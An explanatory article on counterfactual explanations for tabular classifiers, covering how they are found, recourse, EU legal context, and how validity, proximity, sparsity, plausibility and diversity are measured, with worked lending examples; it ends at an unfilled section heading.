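# Counterfactual explanations for tabular classifiers: what a good set looks like and how to judge one

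## What a counterfactual explanation of a tabular prediction is

A counterfactual explanation of a classifier's decision describes how the data about one case would have to differ for the classifier to decide differently. It is usually an altered copy of that case, such as the same loan applicant with a higher salary, whom the classifier would approve. Counterfactual explanations suit tabular data well because each case is a row in a table and each column has a meaning that a person can recognise.

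A tabular classifier assigns each row of a table to a class. In lending, a row describes an applicant, and each column, or feature, records one fact about them. Some features are continuous, such as salary or bank balance. Others are categorical, such as whether the applicant owns a home, rents or has a mortgage. The classifier usually computes a score from these values, often an estimated probability, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), for instance, the lender grants a loan only if the score is at least 0.5. The lender chooses the threshold. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) points out that a lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high estimated chance of default if the interest rate is also high.

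Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a lender that scores applicants by adding their annual salary to five times their bank balance, and approves anyone who reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short. That applicant's row is the original input, and the lender would approve two altered copies of it.

| | Original input | Counterfactual A | Counterfactual B |
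|---|---|---|---|
| Annual salary | $75,000 | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| Bank balance | $25,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 |
| Score | $200,000 | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| Decision | Refused | Approved | Approved |

Each altered copy is a counterfactual, and approval is the desired class.

The main alternative to a counterfactual explanation is a list of important features. Methods such as SHAP and LIME give every feature a weight for its contribution to one prediction. US law requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons", and lenders commonly answer with the features that have the largest weights. Such a list can be accurate and still leave the applicant not knowing what to change to get approved. Suppose, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues do, that income and loan amount have the largest weights in a refusal. The weights don't show whether changing one of them would be enough, whether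 the applicant would have to change both, or whether even changing both would fall short.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) measured how often this happens. They trained a logistic regression on HELOC, a dataset on home equity credit lines from the credit-scoring company FICO, and used SHAP and LIME to draw up separate lists of four features for every refused applicant. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, no feature could reverse the refusal by changing on its own. This was partly due to the model, because no permitted change would have helped 22.2% of the refused applicants, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features together. Even a perfect list would therefore have failed this test for 59% of them. SHAP and LIME still did clearly worse, though neither was designed to explain decisions.

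A list of features also doesn't show how much to change each one. On another lending dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve this person at 66%, refuse them at 55%, and approve them again below about 50%. A counterfactual at least gives a value to aim for, such as 66%. But it gives only that one value, and an applicant who paid off a little more debt than it suggested would be refused.

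### How Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell find one

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out the formulation that later methods extend. It defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the model returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different and all other variables had stayed the same. In the paper's example, a lender refuses a person with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000.

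To find such a row, they search for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The original input is x, the candidate counterfactual is x′, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the target score. The first term is the squared difference between the candidate's score and the target, so minimizing it pushes the candidate towards the desired class. The second term is the candidate's distance from the original input, and it keeps the changes small. The number λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second, and the procedure raises it until the score is close enough to the target. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's weights to fit fixed data, this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the candidate's feature values.

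For the distance, they divide the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its values from their median, and add up the results. This puts features with very different ranges on one scale. In the loan example, suppose that salaries have a MAD of $20,000 and balances a MAD of $2,000. Counterfactual B is closer in dollars, with a change of $5,000 against $25,000 for A, but A is closer in MAD units, at 1.25 against 2.5. The nearest counterfactual therefore depends on the distance measure, and a poor measure can produce unrealistic counterfactuals. When Wachter and colleagues used a plain squared distance on records of law students, with race fixed at one of its two permitted values, the search returned grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the result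 easier to read.

### A claim about the model and a claim about the world

"The classifier would approve this altered row" is a claim about software that anyone with access to the classifier can check by running the row. "If you raise your salary to $100,000, you will get the loan" is a causal claim, and whether it is true depends on what else changes when your salary goes up.

Karimi and colleagues show the gap with the same applicant. Suppose that people in this applicant's position save 30% of their salary. A $10,000 rise to $85,000 then adds $3,000 in savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. The applicant therefore doesn't need the $25,000 rise in Counterfactual A. Acting on a counterfactual can also fail to improve the prediction. In their second example, a farming team considers moving a rice paddy uphill because a counterfactual with a higher altitude has a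 better predicted yield. Higher ground is colder, and once the temperature falls the prediction may not improve. They prove that changing just the features a counterfactual changes is guaranteed to produce that counterfactual only if those features don't affect any others. Real tables seldom meet that condition. The lender must also keep the same model while the applicant makes the changes.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. Accurate ones are hard to build, harder to explain to an applicant, and unnecessary for some purposes. If the lender has recorded a salary wrongly, for example, correcting it changes nothing else in the row. The assumption that features vary independently is therefore right for an applicant checking their file for errors, though it is a poor one for planning the next two years.

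Research on recourse studies this kind of planning. Recourse is a course of action a person can take to obtain the desired decision. A counterfactual offers recourse only if it is actionable, meaning that the person could make the suggested changes. Researchers add actionability to the search as constraints. In examples from Cheon and colleagues, age is immutable, the number of late payments must be a whole number, and a longer account history must come with a higher age.

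A person can have a counterfactual but no recourse. One of their toy models refuses everyone aged 60 or over, regardless of savings. A 65-year-old with ample savings has a valid counterfactual, the same row with an age under 60, but cannot act on it. The share of people in this position depends heavily on the classifier. On HELOC, 22.2% of refused applicants had no recourse under logistic regression and 53.1% under XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, although the two models refused nearly the same share of people.

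### Four uses

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change next time. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) added a fourth purpose, to help people who build or audit the model find its faults.

*Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) gives HELOC examples that show how these uses differ. One applicant with a "bad" score would have had a "good" one if their external risk estimate had been 72 rather than −9, which is the code for a missing record. The applicant now understands the refusal and can contest it by supplying the missing figure. Other counterfactuals involve less revolving debt or a longer time since the last missed payment, so the applicant can act on them by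 reducing the debt or waiting. A developer would be interested in a counterfactual where the score improved because a missed payment was more recent. FICO requires that the model never behave that way, so a single such counterfactual would prove a fault. Russell's model produced none.

Helping a person change a prediction and auditing the model can require different counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which bail applicants would reoffend. It predicts that an African-American woman over 45 with ten prior offences and a felony charge will reoffend. In one counterfactual, only her race changes, to Caucasian, and the prediction flips. She cannot act on this, but it shows an auditor that the model's output for her depends on her race. A developer who held race fixed, which is sensible for recourse, would not have seen this counterfactual.

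A counterfactual that changes a person's race can show that the decision depends on race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways the decision depends on the data. Dependence on race also does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. For bias across a whole population, they expect large-scale statistical analysis to work better than explanations of single decisions.

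### What European law asks for

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, and they offered counterfactuals as a way to go further than the law did. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since read the law differently. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held in February 2025 that the GDPR gives a person in this position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects.

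Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For profiling of the kind at issue, the Court said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different. This is close to describing a counterfactual, and a commentary from the Swiss legal site CDBF explicitly connects it to the 2017 proposal. The judgment allows a national court to accept such an explanation but does not oblige any company to provide one.

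According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A counterfactual that changes an immutable feature can still serve that purpose. Separately, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act grants a right to explanation in areas that the Act classes as high-risk.

### From one counterfactual to a set

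A single counterfactual may involve facts that are correct and out of the person's control, even though other changes would also have worked. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended offering several. They suggested minimizing their formula from different random starting rows and keeping the different answers. Russell noticed that this cannot work for linear classifiers, because the formula then has only one minimum and every search ends there.

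Russell's method, which applies to linear classifiers, finds the nearest counterfactual, bars the changes it made, and searches again, dropping any ban that would leave no solution. This produces a list in rough order of distance, which is useful for auditing a model as well as for giving people a choice. In the law student data, a white student with an entrance exam score of 39 and a grade average of 3.1 had an above-average prediction. The nearest counterfactual that would have put this student below average lowered the exam score to 33.9. The second lowered the grade average to 2.5. The third changed only the student's race, to black. Someone who saw only the first would not have known that race affected the prediction. On HELOC, the later counterfactuals in the list change so many features that Russell advises against showing them to consumers.

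Mothilal and colleagues wanted sets for a wider range of models. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), works with any differentiable classifier, including neural networks, and searches for all the counterfactuals in a set at once, rewarding differences among them. Their main argument is that more varied suggestions are more likely to include one the person can act on in their circumstances. They drew this hypothesis from research on search engines and recommendation systems, where variety helps users. They evaluated their sets by calculation and left tests with people to later work, noting that too many options might also make choosing harder. Five properties recur in work of this kind: validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and diversity.

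Four public datasets supply many of the examples. The feature counts are those after preparation by Mothilal and colleagues.

- Adult comes from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict from eight features whether a person earns more than $50,000.
- German Credit describes people who took a loan from one bank, with 20 features and a label of good or bad credit risk.
- LendingClub covers loans made through an online peer-to-peer lender from 2007 to 2011, and the task is to predict repayment from eight features.
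- COMPAS, which the news organisation ProPublica collected, has five features on bail applicants, and the task is to predict whether they will reoffend within two years.

The classifiers in that study are the researchers' own, not a bank's or a court's. Their neural networks were right on 82% of test cases for Adult, 77% for German Credit, 67% for COMPAS and 66% for LendingClub. A counterfactual can therefore describe the LendingClub model accurately even though the model misclassifies about one loan in three.

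## Five properties and how they are measured

A small invented example is enough to calculate all five properties by hand. An applicant earns $40,000 a year, has $2,000 in savings, wants to borrow $12,000 and rents a home. The lender's classifier computes a score:

score = income / 10,000 + savings / 2,000 − loan / 4,000, plus 1 for owning a home

The lender approves anyone who scores 4 or more, and this applicant scores 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. The MADs are $10,000 for income, $2,000 for savings and $4,000 for the loan. The score uses these same numbers, so changing any of the three features by one MAD changes it by 1. Two methods each suggest three counterfactuals.

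| | Income | Savings | Loan | Home | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | $40,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | Rents | 2.0 |
| Set A | **$60,000** | $2,000 | $12,000 | Rents | 4.0 |
| | **$61,000** | $2,000 | $12,000 | Rents | 4.1 |
| | **$62,000** | $2,000 | $12,000 | Rents | 4.2 |
| Set B | **$60,000** | $2,000 | $12,000 | Rents | 4.0 |
| | $40,000 | $2,000 | **$4,000** | Rents | 4.0 |
| | $40,000 | **$6,000** | $12,000 | Rents | 4.0 |

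### Validity

Validity is the share of suggestions that the classifier really puts in the desired class. Mothilal and colleagues count identical rows only once:

validity = number of different successful rows / number of counterfactuals requested

Both sets have a validity of 3/3. If a method instead suggested incomes of $55,000, $60,000 and $60,000, the validity would be one third, because $55,000 scores only 3.5 and the repeated $60,000 counts only once. A plain count of successes would give two thirds.

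Duplicates are common enough to matter. Mothilal and colleagues requested ten counterfactuals per person on COMPAS. The next best method after DiCE ran separate searches from random starting points, and most of the rows it returned were duplicates or invalid. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) reviewed methods that return several counterfactuals and warned that many of them produce redundant ones when a user asks for more.

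Other studies generate one counterfactual per person and define validity as the share of people for whom the method succeeds. They usually calculate the remaining properties from the successes alone. For example, *TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) tested five methods on 1,000 rows from each of several financial datasets. One method, REVISE, succeeded for only 13% of the rows from the Give Me Some Credit dataset, so its other scores there describe about 130 people. If a method succeeds mainly for people who were already close to approval, its average distance will look small.

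A yes-or-no measure also doesn't show how narrowly a row passes or fails. The R package *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2023) measures the gap between a row's score and the nearest acceptable score. The $55,000 income has a gap of 0.5, and every valid row has a gap of 0. This measure separates near misses from bad ones but still treats all passes alike. Every row in Set B scores exactly 4, so all three would fail if the lender raised the threshold to 4.1, while two of the rows in Set A would still pass. Brughmans, Leyman and Martens (2022) point out in *NICE* that a change of model can have the same effect.

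Reporting the classifier's estimated probability for the desired class alongside validity shows how far the counterfactuals are past the decision threshold. *DiCoFlex* (Furman, Marszalek and colleagues, 2025) reports both for LendingClub. The method of Wachter and colleagues had a validity of 95%, but its average probability was only 0.53, barely over the threshold. DiCoFlex, which samples counterfactuals from a model of the data, had a validity of 100% and an average probability of 0.999.

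### Proximity

Proximity is closeness to the original input, and the usual measure is a distance, where smaller is better. Wachter and colleagues added up the MAD-scaled changes. Mothilal and colleagues take their mean over the d continuous features:

distance(c, x) = (1/d) · Σ |c_p − x_p| / MAD_p

Here c_p is the value of feature p in the counterfactual and x_p is its value in the original input. Raising the income to $60,000 is a change of two MADs, and the other two continuous features stay the same, so the distance is (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.667. The loan and savings options in Set B are also changes of two MADs each, so the set's mean distance is 0.667. The distances in Set A are 0.667, 0.700 and 0.733, with a mean of 0.700.

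For categorical features, Mothilal and colleagues measure distance as the share of features whose value differs. They considered measures that account for how common each value is, but decided that a value's frequency is a poor guide to how hard it is to attain. A degree, for example, is hard to obtain however many people have one. Counting mismatches doesn't capture that difficulty either, but it is simple.

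They report the two distances separately, and both matter. Suppose a counterfactual raises the applicant's income to $50,000 and changes the home from rented to owned. It scores 5 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 4, so it is valid. Its continuous distance is 0.333, half that of any row in Set B. But its categorical distance is 1, the maximum, because the only categorical feature has changed. Judged by continuous distance alone, this counterfactual would look like the easiest option, even though it requires buying a home.

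Distance is also a poor guide to effort. A $20,000 raise, an $8,000 smaller loan and $4,000 more in savings are each 0.667 away. The applicant could ask for a smaller loan today, might save $4,000 in a year or two, and may never get a 50% raise. The formula also doesn't depend on direction, so a $20,000 pay cut is as far away as a $20,000 raise.

Some studies use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An income of $50,000 with savings of $4,000 also scores 4, and it changes each of the two features by one MAD. The absolute changes add up to 2, the same as for the $60,000 income, but the Euclidean distance is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41, against 2 for changing the income alone. Minimizing Euclidean distance therefore favors two moderate changes over one larger one.

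### Sparsity

Sparsity means changing few features, and the basic measure is the number of features whose values differ from the original input. Each of the six rows in the example changes one feature. Brughmans and colleagues trace the preference for short explanations to psychological research showing that people can process only about five to nine pieces of information at once.

Counting the changed features is a very rough way to measure sparsity, because a suggested raise of $200 and one of $10,000 both count as one change. Proximity measures the size of the change, which is one reason to report both properties.

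For continuous features, the number of changed features depends on how large a difference must be to count as a change. A search that adjusts numbers in small steps may leave the savings at $2,001 instead of $2,000. An exact count includes this as a change, though no applicant would care about it. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) counts a feature only if it moves by more than 0.0001. In *DiCoFlex*, Furman and colleagues use a much larger threshold of 5% of the feature's range.

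The choice of counting rule has a large effect. Panagiotou and colleagues, who used an exact count, found that the method of Wachter and colleagues changed 100% of the numerical features on LendingClub. Furman and colleagues, who used the 5% rule, found that it changed 70%. The counterfactuals were probably similar, as both studies reported a validity of 95% and an average numerical distance of about 1.3. But a high tolerance can hide changes that matter. If incomes in the loan data span $200,000, the 5% rule ignores changes of up to $10,000, so the row that raises the income by $10,000 and changes rented to owned would count as changing only the home.

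Many papers divide the number of changed features by the total number of features. This makes scores hard to compare across datasets, since one change is 25% of the features in the loan example but about 4% in a table with 23 features.

Sparsity is also hard to build into a gradient-based search. The count of changed features jumps by one as soon as a value moves, so it provides no useful gradient. Mothilal and colleagues instead increase sparsity after the search. They restore slightly changed continuous features to their original values one at a time, as long as the row stays in the desired class.

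### Plausibility

Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles rows in the data. Brughmans and colleagues note that it "cannot be measured directly", so researchers use several substitutes.

The simplest is the distance to the nearest real row. Suppose that the lender's records contain two approved renters. One has an income of $58,000, savings of $3,000 and a loan of $12,000. The other has an income of $45,000, savings of $2,000 and a loan of $5,000. The distances from each row of Set B, in the same MAD units as before, are:

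| Suggestion | To the renter earning $58,000 | To the renter earning $45,000 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $60,000 | 0.233 | 1.083 | 0.233 |
| Loan of $4,000 | 1.433 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Savings of $6,000 | 1.100 | 1.417 | 1.100 |

The savings option is unusual because no approved renter combines a modest income and a fairly large loan with $6,000 in savings. Researchers average over several neighbours so that a single unusual record doesn't make a strange counterfactual look ordinary. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses the five nearest.

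A counterfactual's plausibility depends on which records it is compared with. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, some studies use all the data and others only rows of one class. Suppose the records also contain a refused renter with an income of $38,000, savings of $5,500 and a loan of $13,000, who is 0.233 from the savings option. If refused applicants count, the savings option is exactly as plausible as the $60,000 income, but if only approved applicants count, it remains less plausible. Comparing with all applicants shows whether people like this exist, and comparing only with approved ones shows whether such people have got loans.

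A fixed distance can mean different things in different parts of the data. Applicants with ordinary incomes may have many close neighbours, while very rich applicants are far from everyone. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing the density of rows around the counterfactual with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the counterfactual is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means it is isolated. If real rows in one region are typically 0.05 apart, a counterfactual 0.5 away from them would have a factor of roughly 10. In a region where real rows are 2 apart, the same gap would give a factor of about 1. Recent papers such as *FCx* (2026) use this measure.

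Some software reports the local outlier factor (LOF) with a minus sign, which changes the result of formulas that use it. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator with a reward that contains the term exp(min(0, LOF + 1)). With the usual positive factor, this term always equals 1 and has no effect. It works as intended with the minus sign, giving an ordinary row at −1 the full reward of 1 and an isolated row at −3 a reward of 0.14.

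A third approach estimates the probability density of the data and evaluates it at the counterfactual, usually as a logarithm, where higher is better. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 14 methods, does this with a normalizing flow. This neural network learns a reversible transformation between the data and a simple distribution such as a bell curve, so the model's density can be calculated exactly. The benchmark fits the flow separately to the rows that the classifier puts in each class.

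The density is still an estimate, and different estimators give very different values. *DiCoFlex* (Furman et al.) compared four estimators on the Adult dataset. The average log density of the same data was 43.3 under the best normalizing flow and −30.5 under kernel density estimation, an older method that places a small bump on every data point and adds them up. A log density of 20 would be below average for the flow but far above average for kernel density estimation. The values also depend on units, since recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars adds 6.9 to every log density. This doesn't change the ranking of counterfactuals, but it means log densities can't be compared between studies that use different units.

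Brughmans and colleagues, and more recently *Fair Recourse for All* (2026), use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress rows and reconstruct them. After training on real data, it tends to reconstruct unusual rows badly, so a large reconstruction error on a counterfactual suggests that the counterfactual is implausible.

All these measures compare the counterfactual with other people, not with the applicant's own circumstances. Some methods return a real row from the data. The approved renter who earns $45,000 and borrows $5,000 would be a valid counterfactual with a distance of zero to the data, the most plausible score possible. Actionability, a separate property, covers whether this applicant could reach that row. A rare combination may be easy to reach. The savings option looks odd because few approved renters have done it, but that doesn't make saving $4,000 difficult.

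### Diversity

The first four properties can be calculated for one counterfactual at a time and then averaged. Diversity exists only between counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues evaluate it with two averages over all pairs in the set:

- the mean pairwise distance, which uses the same formula as proximity but compares counterfactuals with each other
- the share of features that differ between the two members of a pair.

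In Set A, the incomes differ by $1,000 or $2,000, so the pairwise distances are 0.033, 0.033 and 0.067, with a mean of 0.044. Each pair differs in one feature out of four, a share of 0.25. In Set B, every pair differs by two MADs in each of two features, so each distance is (2 + 2)/3 = 1.333 and the share is 0.50.

During its search, DiCE uses a different measure, the determinant of a matrix K. Each entry of K turns the distance between two counterfactuals into a similarity:

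K_ij = 1 / (1 + distance(c_i, c_j))

Identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The diagonal entries are all 1, because every counterfactual is identical to itself. For three counterfactuals with pairwise similarities a, b and c, the determinant is:

det(K) = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

In Set B all three similarities are 1/2.333 = 0.429, and the determinant is about 0.606. In Set A they are 0.968, 0.968 and 0.938, and the determinant is about 0.004. The determinant approaches 1 as the counterfactuals all get farther apart, and it is 0 if any two are identical. Mothilal and colleagues add small random numbers to the diagonal because the calculation becomes unreliable when counterfactuals are almost the same.

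Set B is more diverse by all three measures. For two other sets, which contain only rows the lender would approve, the measures differ on which is more diverse.

| Set | Mean pairwise distance | Share of features that differ | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: incomes of $60,000, $61,000 and $62,000 | 0.044 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| B: higher income, smaller loan or more savings | 1.333 | 0.50 | 0.606 |
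| C: income of $60,000 twice, and a loan of $4,000 | 0.889 | 0.33 | 0 |
| D: incomes of $60,000, $100,000 and $140,000 | 1.778 | 0.25 | 0.658 |

Set C contains a duplicate, so its determinant is zero. Its averages are still fairly high because the loan option is far from both copies of the income option. The determinant is therefore useful in a search, where a repeated suggestion wastes a place in the set. It is less useful for describing a set, because Set A has a higher determinant than Set C even though Set A arguably gives the applicant only one distinct option and Set C gives two.

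Set D is more worrying because both distance-based measures rank it above Set B, even though its three suggestions are all pay raises, differing only in size, and the largest is enormous. Its mean distance from the original input is 2.0, three times that of Set B. Only the share of features that differ shows that the three suggestions change the same feature. Distance-based diversity therefore needs to be read together with this share and with proximity.

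*Unifying VXAI* lists another measure, the number of pairs farther apart than a threshold. With a threshold of 1, Set B has three such pairs and Set A has none. With a threshold of 0.03, both sets have three such pairs.

Laugel and colleagues point out that researchers also disagree about what should differ between counterfactuals. Some want counterfactuals with very different feature values. Others want different actions, so that raising a value and lowering it count as different suggestions. A third group wants different trade-offs between the quality criteria, such as one counterfactual that is very close to the original input and another that changes very few features.

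In *DiCoFlex*, Furman and colleagues use the hypervolume to measure the spread of these trade-offs. Each counterfactual is a point in a space whose axes are the quality criteria, and the hypervolume is usually the size of the region made up of all points that at least one counterfactual in the set matches or beats on every criterion. Suppose the criteria are distance and number of features changed. All three rows of Set B have a distance of 0.667 and one change, so they occupy the same point, and the second and third rows add nothing to the hypervolume. In Set A, the rows with incomes of $61,000 and $62,000 also add nothing, because they are slightly worse than the $60,000 row. The two sets therefore have the same hypervolume, although Set B offers three different options and Set A offers three versions of a pay rise.

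### How scaling and encoding change the numbers

MAD scaling made the three options in Set B equally distant, but other scales do not. A common choice is the Gower distance, which Dandl and colleagues use. It divides each numerical change by the feature's range in the data, counts each categorical mismatch as 1, and averages over all features. Suppose the range is $200,000 for income, $50,000 for savings and $20,000 for loans.

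| Suggestion | MAD-scaled distance | Categorical mismatch | Gower distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $60,000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Loan of $4,000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Savings of $6,000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.020 |
| Income of $50,000 and an owned home | 0.333 | 1 | 0.263 |

The smaller loan is now five times as far away as the extra savings. The option with an owned home was nearest on the continuous measure alone but is now farthest, because one categorical mismatch counts as much as moving income across its entire range.

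Ranges also depend on the two most extreme records. Adding a single applicant with $500,000 in savings would make the same savings option appear about ten times closer, but would hardly change the MAD. However, if more than half the applicants have no savings, the MAD of savings is zero and the formula divides by zero.

The What-If Tool, a program for exploring models, treats categories differently. According to Dandl and colleagues, it sets the distance for a mismatch to the probability that two random rows share the same value, so a mismatch counts more on a feature where most people are alike. If half of all applicants rent and half own, the distance is 0.5. If 90% rent and 10% own, it is 0.82.

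Diversity scores also depend on the scale. With Gower distances in K, the determinant for Set B falls from 0.606 to 0.016. A determinant is therefore meaningful only if the distance used is known. It can compare two sets on the same scale, but no general value counts as diverse.

Distances can differ even when features are scaled the same way. Panagiotou and colleagues and *FlowCF* (2026) both divide numerical features by their standard deviation, which is more sensitive to extreme values than the MAD. Panagiotou and colleagues then add up the changes, whereas *FlowCF* averages them over the numerical features. On a table with 14 numerical features, the sum would be 14 times as large as the average for the same counterfactual.

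Categorical features raise a further problem, because most classifiers need numeric inputs. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. In the loan example, home status can be own, rent or mortgage, so it becomes three columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. The loan row then has six columns instead of four. Changing from renting to owning changes two columns, even though it changes only one feature.

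One-hot encoding affects distances as well as counts. If continuous features run from 0 to 1, a change of category adds 2 to the sum of absolute changes, twice as much as moving income across its whole range. If they run from −1 to 1, as in the data that Liedeker and colleagues prepared, the two changes count equally. With Euclidean distance and a scale from 0 to 1, the category change alone counts as √2, or about 1.41. Calculating the measures on the original table avoids these artefacts. Mothilal and colleagues search with features scaled from 0 to 1 and one-hot columns, but evaluate the counterfactuals on the original features.

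The encoding can also influence which counterfactuals a method finds. Panagiotou and colleagues looked at versions of several methods that round the one-hot columns after every search step. If a step moves the column for renting from 1 to 0.8 and the column for owning from 0 to 0.1, rounding restores the applicant to renting, so the change never accumulates. DiCE also adds a penalty when the columns for one feature don't sum to 1. On Adult, 94% of the features that DiCE used were numerical, although only four of the table's 12 features were.

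That figure may not hold for DiCE in general. DiCE changed 2% of the categorical features on Adult in Panagiotou and colleagues' tests, but 56% in *DiCoFlex*, where Furman and colleagues used the same formula. Panagiotou and colleagues evaluated one counterfactual per person, while Furman and colleagues generated up to 100 and sampled ten, and a search for many different rows may have to change more categories. The rounding problem is real, but its severity seems to depend on how people run the method.

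### The same name for different quantities

In *CEL*, Furman and colleagues complain that metrics "are defined differently" from study to study. The table shows how much the results can differ by applying five published definitions to the row with the $60,000 income. It uses the scaling that each work describes and a standard deviation of $25,000 for income.

| Work | "Sparsity" | "Proximity" |
|---|---|---|
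| Mothilal and colleagues | 0.75 | −0.667 |
| Dandl and colleagues | 1 | 0.025 |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | 0.33 numerical, 0 categorical | 0.800 |
| *FlowCF* | 0.33 numerical, 0 categorical | 0.267 |
| Liedeker and colleagues | 1 | 0.200 |

Lower is better in every row except the one for Mothilal and colleagues. They define sparsity as the share of features that stay the same and negate the continuous distance, so higher is better for both. The review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) repeats these definitions, and *FCx* also negates its distance. Both conventions are reasonable, but confusing them reverses the ranking of methods.

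Some papers mix the conventions. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* counts changed features, so lower sparsity is better, but defines proximity as 1 minus a scaled Euclidean distance, so higher proximity is better. It describes this as consistent with Mothilal and colleagues, who use absolute changes in MAD units. In *CEL*, sparsity is the share of features that change. The paper praises DiCE for having the "lowest sparsity" among methods for single predictions and later for giving some of the "sparsest" explanations, but elsewhere it presents "significantly higher sparsity" as an advantage of another group of methods. The confusion comes partly from ordinary English, in which a sparse explanation is one with few changes, so "high sparsity" sounds like a good thing.

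Plausibility can refer to different ideas. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2025), in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints*, use it to mean that a counterfactual respects the relationships between features. Their method learns these relationships from data or takes them from an expert, and penalizes counterfactuals that break them. One of their examples is the rule that a man cannot be pregnant. A counterfactual could obey every such rule and still be far from any real row, or it could break a rule and still be close to real rows if the distance is averaged over many features and only one is wrong.

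Diversity is the most confusing property. Liedeker and colleagues calculate it within a single counterfactual, from the features that it changes. They take 1 minus the normalized mutual information for each pair of changed features and average over the pairs. Normalized mutual information runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much information one feature gives about the other. A counterfactual that changes income and home ownership gets a low score if richer people in the data usually own their homes, and a high score if the two features are unrelated. The score does not measure whether a person has several options to choose from. It needs at least two changed features, so it is undefined for every row in Sets A and B.

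## Why the properties conflict and how a set can help

Improving a counterfactual on one property often makes it worse on another. Some of these conflicts follow from geometry, so no search method can avoid them.

Proximity can conflict with plausibility. The nearest counterfactual lies just across the decision boundary, and a classifier that separates two classes well usually has its boundary in the gap between them, where there are few rows. Suppose most applicants the invented lender refuses score about 2, most it approves score about 6, and the boundary is at 4. For a typical refused applicant, the nearest counterfactual scores about 4, which is unusual for either group. A counterfactual that looked like a typical approved applicant would be twice as far away.

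The distance measure adds to the problem because it treats each feature separately. If people with large savings nearly always have high incomes, a row with large savings and a modest income may be close to the original input but unlike any row in the data. The classifier was not trained on such rows, so it is extrapolating when it approves this one.

Whether sparsity conflicts with proximity depends on the distance measure. In their paper on the R package, Dandl and colleagues note that sparse counterfactuals tend to be close, while Laugel and colleagues call sparsity and closeness "often at odds". Both can be right. If the invented lender's applicant adds up absolute changes, a pay rise of $20,000 is as close as any valid row, so there is no conflict. Under Euclidean distance there is one:

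| Change | Features changed | Euclidean distance in MADs |
|---|---|---|
| Income up $20,000 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Income up $10,000, savings up $2,000 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Income up $6,667, savings up $1,333, loan down $2,667 | 3 | 1.15 |

Diminishing returns can cause the same conflict with absolute changes. Suppose the first MAD of improvement in any feature is worth a full point and each further MAD is worth half a point. A pay rise alone would then have to be $30,000, or 3 MADs, while a $10,000 rise with $2,000 more in savings would still be enough, at 2 MADs in total.

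Diversity conflicts with proximity because two counterfactuals can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the original input. If they are 2 apart, at least one must be 1 or more away from the input. Across a whole set, the mean distance between members is at most twice their mean distance from the input. Set B, which offers a higher income, a smaller loan or more savings, is at this limit, with a mean distance of 1.333 between members and 0.667 from the input. It could become more diverse by this measure only if its members moved further from the input on average. Mothilal and colleagues accept that no method can maximize both properties and conclude that the right balance depends on the application.

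### The resemblance to adversarial examples

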